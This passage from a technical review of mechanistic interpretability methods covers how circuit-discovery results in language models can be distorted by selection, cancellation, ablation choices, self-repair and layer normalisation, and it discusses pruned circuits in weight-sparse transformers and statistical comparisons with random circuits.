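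How much this matters depends on the claim. The published cases are meant to show that certain mechanisms exist, and one well-tested example is enough for that. They can't show how often the mechanisms occur, because the mechanisms might be more or less common in the prompts that gave no insight. Lindsey and colleagues do give a rate for one finding, reporting features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the model's rhyming poems that they investigated. In the other half, the model might not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder might have failed to capture the features.

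Selection also makes each published case a little less trustworthy. Suppose a researcher produces graphs for 100 prompts. The graph is correct and readable for 21 of them. It is wrong or unreadable for the other 79, but about four of those (5%) seem to give a clear explanation anyway. If the researcher publishes all 25 graphs that seem clear, 16% of the published graphs are false, although only 5% of the bad graphs were misleading. A reader who sees only the 25 cannot work this out. Reporting the share of successes, as Lindsey and colleagues did, at least shows the reader that the cases were selected.

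Interventions on the real model can rule out some false explanations, provided the results could have contradicted them. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to run these follow-up experiments only after choosing the case studies. Both practices help, but their technique holds earlier activations in place up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the effects agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. To judge a set of such case studies, a reader would want to know how many prompts the researchers traced, how many graphs they judged satisfying, and how many of those graphs were consistent with the intervention results.

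### Two ways to get a good score by accident

Keeping only the top-ranked heads can select heads that ranked high by chance. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect on some task. A researcher ablates each head on 100 prompts and averages the fall in logit difference. If the fall varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, each average has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05. The largest of 144 independent averages will typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, or 0.13. That is almost 4% of GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56 on indirect object identification, so a head with no effect could pass a threshold of 1% or 2%.

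A result of 2.6 standard errors would look convincing for a head chosen in advance, because chance produces one that large only about once in 200 tries. But here the researcher tested 144 heads. The 20 highest-ranking heads would average about 1.6 standard errors, or 0.08 each, so together they would seem to account for 1.6 of the logit difference. On fresh prompts, the expected effect of each is zero. If a head has a real effect, its estimate will usually shrink on fresh prompts but not disappear.

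Finer components make the problem worse. Among 32,491 edges with no effect, the largest measured effect would be about 4.1 standard errors above zero. A fixed cut-off that is strict enough for heads may therefore be too lenient for edges. These figures are only a guide, because real measurements share prompts and are not independent.

Using fresh prompts does not address the second accident, cancellation. For example, three components of a model might contribute +4, +3 and −3 to the logit difference, for a total of 4.

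| Components kept | Logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| +4, +3, −3 | 4 | 100% |
| +4 | 4 | 100% |
| +4, +3 | 7 | 175% |
| +4, −3 | 1 | 25% |

Ablating the +3 and −3 components leaves a one-component circuit with 100% faithfulness, even though both contribute to the model's output. Ablating the +3 component alone in the full model would cut the logit difference from 4 to 1. Faithfulness stays at 100% on new prompts as long as the two components offset each other. If the −3 component contributes nothing on some other kind of input, the model's logit difference rises to 7, while the circuit still gives 4.

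The selection methods treat this example differently. Cutting either the +3 edge or the −3 edge alone changes the output by 3, so ACDC would keep both at any threshold below 3. Ranking by absolute score would keep them too. A learned mask would drop the pair, because the one-component circuit has the same loss and a smaller sparsity penalty.

Larger networks offer more opportunities for cancellation. If twenty components are added to the +4, ten contributing +1 and ten contributing −1, then 184,755 of the roughly 1.05 million ways to ablate some or all of the twenty leave the total unchanged. An optimiser that can switch thousands of components on or off has far more such combinations to exploit. Ablating random or adversarially chosen parts of the complement, rather than always the whole, would expose many of these cancellations.

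Hanna and colleagues suspected something similar in one of their own best results. On a task of naming a word's category, a version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit within 2,000 edges, but circuits based on real ablation scores never did as well. They warn that the method may have achieved this faithfulness by missing important heads that work against the answer.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

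These risks all came up in a dispute over some of the smallest and most readable circuits reported for a language model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described the circuits in November 2025 in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest model. The researchers hoped that having so few connections would force a model to keep its procedures separate and simple.

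They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The mask covered nodes, which they define as individual neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They mean-ablated every node outside the circuit, averaging over the training data. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models of similar ability.

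The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Python strings can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. One neuron in the first MLP responds to either mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Almost anyone can follow this circuit, unlike most circuits in dense models.

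The mask training involved more adjustment than the short description suggests. Gao and colleagues retuned eight settings for every combination of model and task, using 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, so each circuit comes from a search over 256 runs. Results were generally poor at first and much better by the end. After pruning, they also fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores, and they say it is "unclear whether this is principled to do in general". Sparse and dense models went through the same search, so comparing them is a fairer measure than any one circuit's score.

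The team chose three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each, working out the mechanism by hand and removing leftover nodes. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, they also removed two redundant parts and rescaled other activations to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide computation that the simplified circuit leaves out, so they checked one of the removals on general training data. Deleting the node raised the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a multiple of an earlier node raised it by only 0.0007, which suggests that it mostly repeated the earlier one.

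The best evidence for the bracket circuit is a prediction about inputs that were not used to find it. According to the circuit, the model measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the average, and the model should close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. A circuit that only fitted the pruning prompts would probably not have predicted this failure.

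### The nonsense task

By February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program had trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and rebuilt the pruning method. The main comparison largely held up. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

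One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went out," with "he" or "she" to match the name. The researcher then replaced the right answers with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model trained on ordinary stories gives these absurd answers, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave them a probability above 95%. On the real task, pruning reached a similar loss with about 10 nodes.

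The circuit can't be an explanation of the full model, which doesn't have this behaviour. Pruning created the behaviour through the choice of what to switch off. The same search produced the circuits for real tasks, so it may have partly created their behaviour too. The difference in size between the real-task and nonsense-task circuits is somewhat reassuring, and gives a rough scale for judging other results. In this model, a 10-node circuit for a two-way choice is smaller than pruning achieved on nonsense, but a 30-node circuit would have been little evidence of a real mechanism.

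The control would have been harder if the ten names had been split into two arbitrary groups. A model that matches pronouns to names already represents each name's gender, so the nonsense circuit only had to attach that information to different words. If pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with arbitrary groups, the case against the method would be stronger, whereas a circuit of several hundred would make the circuits for real tasks more credible.

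### Nodes that change their role

The researcher also compared what individual nodes did before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the phrase back to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, because pruning had removed the nodes that direct its attention. The circuit still gave the right answer because the remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else, so an equal mixture contained little except the name. The circuit therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name.

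Another node responded to male names in the full model, but after pruning it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. A third separated questions from statements only in the pruned circuit. Anyone who labelled these nodes from their activity in the pruned network would have described something that the original network doesn't do. Checking for this takes one more run of the full model on the same prompts.

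The effect on predictions showed up in a simplified version of indirect object identification. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only matching the first name works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender method.

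The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and orderings of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits were still wrong about the model, giving the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Holding out a random share of the pruning prompts wouldn't have caught this, because every pruning prompt had one name of each gender.

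### Rescaling and the choice of ablation

Such small circuits probably score well partly because of layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before a layer uses it. Ablating most of the network shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies what remains. Suppose the full model's stream has size 10 and contains 2 units pointing towards the correct answer, which gives a signal of 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. If a circuit keeps only 0.5 units but its stream shrinks to size 2, the signal rises to 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. With the divisor held at 10, the circuit's signal would be 0.05.

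The researcher tested this by recording the divisors in the full model and using them in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing the divisors also improved the circuits' performance on same-gender prompts for the larger of two models but worsened it for the smaller one, so rescaling can't be the whole problem. All 100 runs for each model shared settings that the researcher had tuned beforehand, and chance in the choice of those settings might explain the difference between the two models.

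The replication contains a post hoc adjustment, which the researcher reports. Gao and colleagues had used mean ablation, but the researcher noticed early on that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, and used it for the rest of the project. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it would have meant a circuit of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The researcher was looking for this kind of error and still chose the ablation method by its score. Because of the switch, the nonsense task and the same-gender failures are direct evidence against pruning with zero ablation, but only indirect evidence against the original results.

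### The defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They concede that mean ablation can push a network into states it doesn't normally enter, but argue that this should hurt performance much more often than help it. The test would then underrate good circuits more than it overrates bad ones. They also ablated the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance. Finally, they argue for averaging activations over general training data rather than resampling them between paired prompts. If both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, swapping activations between them can't reveal the components that copy the name, so the circuit will omit those components.

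The last argument is sound for their tasks. The first is unconvincing because mask training searches for whichever set of ablations lowers the loss. It would be convincing if the ablated nodes had been picked at random, or for a reason unrelated to the score. Even if unnatural states help in only one in a million combinations, a search over thousands of nodes is likely to find some of those combinations. This happened on the nonsense task, at least under zero ablation.

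The necessity check is useful, but it shows only that the full model needs those nodes for the task. The same nodes can do something else in the pruned model. The check doesn't apply to a nonsense task, because the full model has no behaviour on that task to destroy.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that full confidence will require some version of that method. The results so far count against the pruning step more than against training models with sparse weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of pruned circuits. In sparse models, it found descriptions that held up on separate text for as many as 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

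### A procedure for selecting components

A researcher can guard against most of these errors before the first ablation.

1. Split the data. Use one part of the discovery set to score components or train masks and another to choose the settings, and leave the held-out set alone. Hold out whole kinds of prompts as well as random ones, after checking that the full model can do the task on them. Same-gender names would have been one such kind. Then compare the circuit with the full model separately for each kind, since an average can hide a total failure on one of them.

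2. Fix the threshold, along with the ablation and the treatment of normalisation, before scoring the circuits that will serve as evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* chose one ACDC threshold per model by trying a range of values on control inputs. It then used that threshold for all five types of input and scored the circuits on a held-out test split. One of the five types was the control itself, so the other four give the cleaner test.

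3. Report the whole curve of faithfulness against size. A single point may be the one size at which errors happen to cancel. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) recorded the scores of its circuits at every size from 1 to 50 neurons. At 20 neurons, 14 of 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the target word, but ablating the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold for only 11 of them. For some prompts, a small circuit was enough to make the prediction while other routes in the model supported the same word. A report that stopped at the smallest faithful circuit would have missed those routes.

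4. Run a nonsense-task control with the same algorithm, the same settings and as much tuning as the real task received. Use several nonsense tasks, including some that group the inputs arbitrarily, and plot their curves beside the real one. If the curves lie close together, the real circuit's score says little about the model. Random circuits of the same size are a weaker comparison here, because nobody has optimised them.

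5. Repeat the selection with several random seeds, or with fresh draws of prompts if the algorithm has no random element. Report how many runs failed and how the rest behave on the held-out kinds of prompt. Decide beforehand which run to interpret, for instance the one with the median size, because choosing the most readable circuit is another round of selection. Practice still falls short of this. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses a single seed and a single sparsity level in its own studies unless they state otherwise, and lists stability across seeds as mostly unmeasured.

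## Choosing the ablation and reading its result

A researcher who plans to commit to an ablation before scoring a circuit still has to decide which one to use. The choice can move the score of an unchanged circuit from below zero to above 100%. Miller and colleagues measured this on circuits other researchers had already published, so none of the differences they found come from selecting different components.

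### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. The last column of the table gives the settings that produced the 87% Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLPs; the separate query, key and value inputs of each head; neurons; learned features | heads |
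| Component type | nodes; edges; whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Replacement value | zeros; a mean; the activation from another prompt; the activation from a run with random noise added to the input | mean |
| Token positions | all positions; only those the claim specifies | specified positions |
| Direction | remove the signal from a normal run; restore it in a corrupted run | remove |
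| Set | the circuit; its complement | complement |

Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads plus connections but ablated only nodes, so any head they kept could pass information to any later head they kept, even if the circuit had no connection between them. Ablating whole paths would be more precise still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

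Direction and set combine into four different tests:

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| original | ablate the circuit | the behaviour disappears |
| original | ablate the complement | the behaviour survives |
| corrupted | restore the circuit's original activations | the behaviour returns |
| corrupted | restore the complement's original activations | the behaviour stays absent |

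Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behavior. Restoring is the more lenient test, because the restored activations can also reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks those connections.

### What the choices did to the indirect-object score

Miller and colleagues rescored the indirect-object circuit under different combinations of these settings:

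- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores.
- Taking each activation from another ABC prompt (one with three unrelated names), instead of averaging over many, gave lower scores. The difference was statistically clear for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, and not only at those the circuit specifies, consistently gave lower scores.

Some combinations put the score above 100% and others below 0%. The combination of edges and specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, and its median score was well above 100%. The connections that the circuit leaves out must therefore, on balance, reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues think the original team would have trusted the circuit less after seeing such a result and might have chosen different edges.

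The circuit also scored higher when the answer was the second name in the sentence than when it was the first, so a single score over both orders depends on the proportion of prompts in each order.

The score also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the mean, probably because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their names, which add noise to the run. This noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. Resample ablation uses one prompt at a time and so has the most noise, which may partly explain its lower scores. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template, so a larger set would probably have raised their 87%.

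Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a circuit that fills in argument names in Python docstrings. When they ablated edges, the circuit performed much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. It scored low when they restricted it to the token positions its discoverers had specified, so much of its computation seems to happen at other positions.

### Averages and single prompts

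Even with the ablation fixed, the score depends on whether the researcher averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 4. Averaging first gives a score of 100%, while dividing first gives 140%.

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
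|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | |

Dividing the average differences gives 3 ÷ 3 = 100%, while averaging the two percentages gives 140%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages for the same circuit and got a substantially higher score.

The average of percentages gives the most weight to prompts on which the model hardly prefers either name. If the model's difference on the first prompt were 0.01 and the circuit's still 2, that prompt would score 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's avoids this problem but lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the example. A third measure, the average size of the gap between circuit and model, avoids both problems. In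 the example, the gap is 1 on both prompts, or a third of the model's average difference.

Even without the extreme cases, the scores varied widely, with the middle half of the prompts covering a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts, and that researchers should report the worst case as well as the average. The individual scores matter more than the average for explaining how the model completes a given sentence.

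### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

These differences would matter less if one ablation revealed the true circuit and the others were just worse at finding it. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers can read the correct procedure from the program.

One such model computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The program uses the direct edge from the input to the second layer's attention head only to carry each token's position. Positions don't depend on the letters, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy. The output doesn't change, and under this test the edge does not belong in the circuit. Zero ablation would keep the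 edge in the circuit, because deleting the position information breaks the output.

Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation version of the circuit as the correct answer when they tested three search methods, including their own ACDC. The methods used or approximated resample ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and compared their results with the resample version instead, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

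Which version is the true circuit depends on whether the researcher counts working out the position as part of the task. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the explanation should cover why the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only which of the names it outputs.

### What a large drop supports

If ablating a component destroys a behaviour, the component may have carried information the behaviour needs, or the replacement may have put the network into a state where it no longer works properly. Rushing and Nanda warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce. The model was not trained on them, so its response can be erratic.

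Conmy and colleagues preferred resample ablation in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), citing the argument that zeros and means are too far from activations that really occur. Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one from another prompt, so the component can at least produce the new value. The combination of activations can still be abnormal, because that component now responds to a different prompt from the rest of the network.

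How the behaviour fails helps to separate the two explanations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If a component carries the identity of the landmark, replacing its activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" should make "Paris" more likely. If the score for "Rome" falls but the score for "Paris" doesn't rise, the cause could be general damage.

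*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports an unusually clean failure of this kind in models that pick up off-by-one addition from examples such as 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating the heads thought to add the extra 1 made the model give the ordinary sum every time instead of the off-by-one answer. A badly damaged network would be unlikely to add correctly. The result was the same whether the ablation used zeros, means or a replacement tailored to each prompt.

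The replacement also determines what total failure looks like. Miller and colleagues rescored a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With the whole model mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With activations from an athlete in another sport, it was 0%, because the replacement actively named a wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% under that ablation. Without the ablated model's score beside it, a reader might take 33% for partial success. (The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where recall happens and did not claim to have the whole mechanism, so the score doesn't refute them.)

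### Why removing a component may change nothing

A small drop is just as ambiguous, because the model may not use the component or other components may make up for its loss. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the attention heads that were thought to write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a known fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects of each layer. The direct effect is what the layer adds directly to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers, although the team had expected it to be at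 least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit. A layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would then seem to contribute only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues had trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, contrary to the guess in the original work on the indirect-object circuit. They also suspect that important components are more likely to withstand ablation, which would make a small drop especially misleading for those components.

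Rushing and Nanda found the effect for single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varies greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensates and does better without the head.

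Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. It comes from layer normalisation, which usually amplifies what remains after an ablation, as it did in the pruned circuits. If r is the original divisor over the new one, then for a head with nothing but this division after it,

change in the logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

If the correct token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, an ablation that makes r = 1.02 changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. At r = 1.06, the logit changes by 0.60 − 0.53 = +0.07, so removing a helpful head appears to help the model.

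Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They saw zero ablation raise the correct logit through rescaling even when the ablated head had been contributing to that logit. On the 2% of tokens where one head in a small model mattered most, the divisor shrank in all cases under zero ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 91% under resampling. They recommend freezing the divisor, patching individual paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation.

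Circuit discovery can still work despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair. Self-repair is more of a problem for components near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a head that contributes 0.10 drops out of the circuit if the model repairs 70% of the loss from ablating it, while an unrepaired head that contributes 0.06 stays in.

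Small drops in newer models may have a further cause. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is ablated. Across a large set of texts, the similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If the two outputs are the same size, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first.

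Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the output of the preceding layer. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction applied by the next layer, so the net drop will be smaller than the ablated layer's own contribution. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, so experience with circuits in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to the size of the effect in other models.

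A model can therefore use a head without needing it, as when the head has a large direct effect but also has perfect backups. Someone who wants to explain the normal computation cares about use, while someone who wants to disable a behaviour cares about need.

### Removing a signal and restoring it

Researchers can remove a signal from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and the two procedures can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. Suppose component C takes input from components A and B, and all three are on for the original prompt and off for the corrupted one. C could be an AND gate, which is on only when A and B are both on, or an OR gate, which is on when at least one of them is.

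| | Remove A from the normal run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C turns off, so A looks important | C stays off, so A looks irrelevant |
| C = A OR B | C stays on, so A looks irrelevant | C turns on, so A looks important |

The same holds for B. Removal finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and restoration does the reverse. Both procedures always find C.

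AND gates arise when a later component depends on several earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the pair of words raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, removing the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. Restoring them one at a time recovers the behaviour only for the neuron, because its original activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. For the same reason, restoration is a weak test of a finished circuit, since a list of ten heads could pass because the last one is right, even if the other nine are wrong.

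Parallel components behave like OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda include backup heads in this group, but the analogy is imperfect. A backup head that is nearly inactive in the normal run has almost nothing to restore, so restoration will miss it too. Researchers can find it only by removing the main heads and searching again, as Wang and colleagues did.

Removing components in groups would reveal many redundant ones, but the number of possible groups rises quickly with group size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Most studies therefore have to guess which groups to test, and a guess based on what the heads seem to do will miss backups that seem to do something different.

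### Patching part of an activation

Some claims concern only part of an activation, which is a list of numbers. A concept such as gender may correspond to one direction in the space of possible lists. Subspace patching replaces the activation's value along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change the output as the claim predicts while acting through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs.

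A toy network shows how this can happen. A layer outputs three numbers, a, b and c, and the network's answer is 2b + c. The concept takes the value +1 or −1. In normal runs, a and c both equal the concept and b is always 0, so c alone determines the answer. The answer never depends on a, and b is dormant.

On a +1 prompt, (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1) and the answer is 1. Patching in the value from a −1 prompt along the direction halfway between a and b changes a + b from 1 to −1 and leaves a − b at 1. The result is (0, −1, 1), so the answer becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. The output flips as if the patch had changed the concept, although c, the number the network really uses, is still 1.

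Patching a or b alone would have had no effect, so a researcher can check a real network by splitting the direction into the part that later components read and the part they don't, then patching each separately. If neither patch has an effect alone, the effect of the full patch probably comes from an unnatural combination of the two parts.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024) disputes the argument. Treating every patch of this kind as an illusion is a problem because a network may spread a concept over many numbers, only some of which affect later components. A good direction can then include a part that has no effect, so finding such a part doesn't show that the direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, but they argue that researchers need evidence beyond the change in output to show that the network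 normally uses the direction.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) offers two safeguards. The first, taken from Makelov and colleagues, is to patch at a bottleneck such as the residual stream. The second is to choose directions that divide the activation into parts that are as independent as possible, without considering the patch's effect on the output. The second would rule out separating a from c in the toy network, because each determines the other. It also reduces post hoc adjustment, because a large effect is more informative when nobody chose the direction to produce it.

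### Choosing the replacement to minimise loss

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation as another answer to the problem of unnatural values. It replaces an activation with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). Zero and the mean are also constants, so the best constant cannot give a higher loss than either on the data used to fit it.

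Using the best possible constant makes the test of a necessity claim harder to pass. If the model still fails, an unlucky choice of constant can't explain the failure, and the component probably supplies something that has to vary between prompts. But self-repair can still hide part of the loss.

The same procedure makes a sufficiency test easier to pass, because the constants in the complement are extra parameters that the researcher has trained to make the circuit succeed. If "Mary" were the right answer to every prompt, a constant could produce it without any circuit. Fitting the constants on the discovery set and scoring the circuit on other prompts with varied answers would reduce this risk, but the constants would still not be part of the original model's computation.

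### Checks on newer models

Li and Subramani compared zero and mean ablation in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They found circuits for six tasks and measured how much accuracy each model lost on every task when they ablated each circuit. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the losses from zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

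Li and Subramani's result looks far more reassuring than the results for the indirect-object circuit, but they replaced fewer activations, so the choice of replacement value had fewer chances to matter. They ablated the circuit, a small part of the network, whereas Miller and colleagues ablated the complement, which is nearly all of it.

*Circuit Condensation* supports this explanation. Its circuits were built and scored with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, circuits for the Python documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well under a different ablation generally kept most of the network's edges. Sufficiency scores therefore need the most checking for sparse circuits, which are the most attractive as explanations.

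*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for attention heads that help models adapt to low-resource languages, reports a related problem. Its faithfulness scores varied more under zero ablation than under its usual mean ablation. In Llama-3B, a comparison set called "Near-zero" had the highest faithfulness on several languages when all the other heads were set to zero, so the sufficiency test alone would have made it look like the better circuit. Yet setting the "Near-zero" heads themselves to zero did much less harm than zeroing the circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* attributes this to redundancy, or to the removal of other heads that had been interfering.

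So far, the replacement value has mattered less in tests of necessity than in tests of sufficiency. None of these models has more than about 4 billion parameters, so the pattern would still need to be checked in much larger ones.

### From the claim to the ablation

The safest way to choose an ablation is to write down the claim and work out which intervention could prove it wrong. For the indirect-object circuit, several similar-sounding claims lead to different tests:

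| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| These heads choose between the two names. | Ablate the complement, using prompts with the same template and other names. |
| These heads also decide that a name is due. | Ablate the complement with zeros, or with prompts where no name is due. |
| The information travels along these connections. | Ablate every edge outside the circuit, at the positions the claim specifies. |
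| The intact model uses this head. | Patch only the head's path to the component it is supposed to affect. |
| The model cannot do the task without these heads. | Ablate them in the full model, let later components respond, and search for backups. |

The corrupted prompts have to differ from the originals in whatever the claim is about. The original team's first reference set did not meet this requirement. Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that, on this task, the heads that seem necessary can depend on whether the prompts are corrupted by swapping the names or by altering the template. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow differences between prompts while exploring, to isolate what each component tracks, and prompts that vary everything the explanation mentions when confirming a circuit.

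Before running the test, the researcher should then write down all six choices, the reference set and its size, the averaging formula, and the score that would count against the claim. They should also list the reasonable alternatives at this point. Otherwise, they could decide which ones were reasonable after seeing their scores. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly keeps its sets of heads fixed while measuring their effects under removal and under two directions of patching.

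Some alternatives test the same claim in another way, such as with a second sample of ABC prompts or a larger reference set, and their scores should agree with the main score. If they don't, the main score depends on a detail that isn't part of the claim, and the researcher should trust it less. Other alternatives test a different claim. For example, a circuit for choosing between two names may fail under zero ablation because it doesn't include the components that make the model predict a name at all. That failure limits what the researcher can say about the circuit but doesn't refute the narrower claim that it chooses between the names. In both cases, the score for the planned test remains the main result, even if an alternative gives a higher one.

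## Comparing a circuit with random circuits and known circuits

Recovering 60% of a model's logit difference is stronger evidence that a circuit is a good explanation if random circuits of the same size recover 2% than if they recover 55%, in which case the choice of components hardly mattered. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that Wang and colleagues reported how far the indirect-object circuit was from the full model but gave no reference point for judging that distance.

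Shi and colleagues propose five statistical tests. Each gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value below 5% counts as a reason to reject that hypothesis. Three of the tests (equivalence, independence and minimality) check whether a circuit meets the standard of a perfect one. The other two (sufficiency and partial necessity) compare it with random circuits.

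### Equivalence

For each prompt, Shi and colleagues calculate

Δ = the circuit's score − the full model's score

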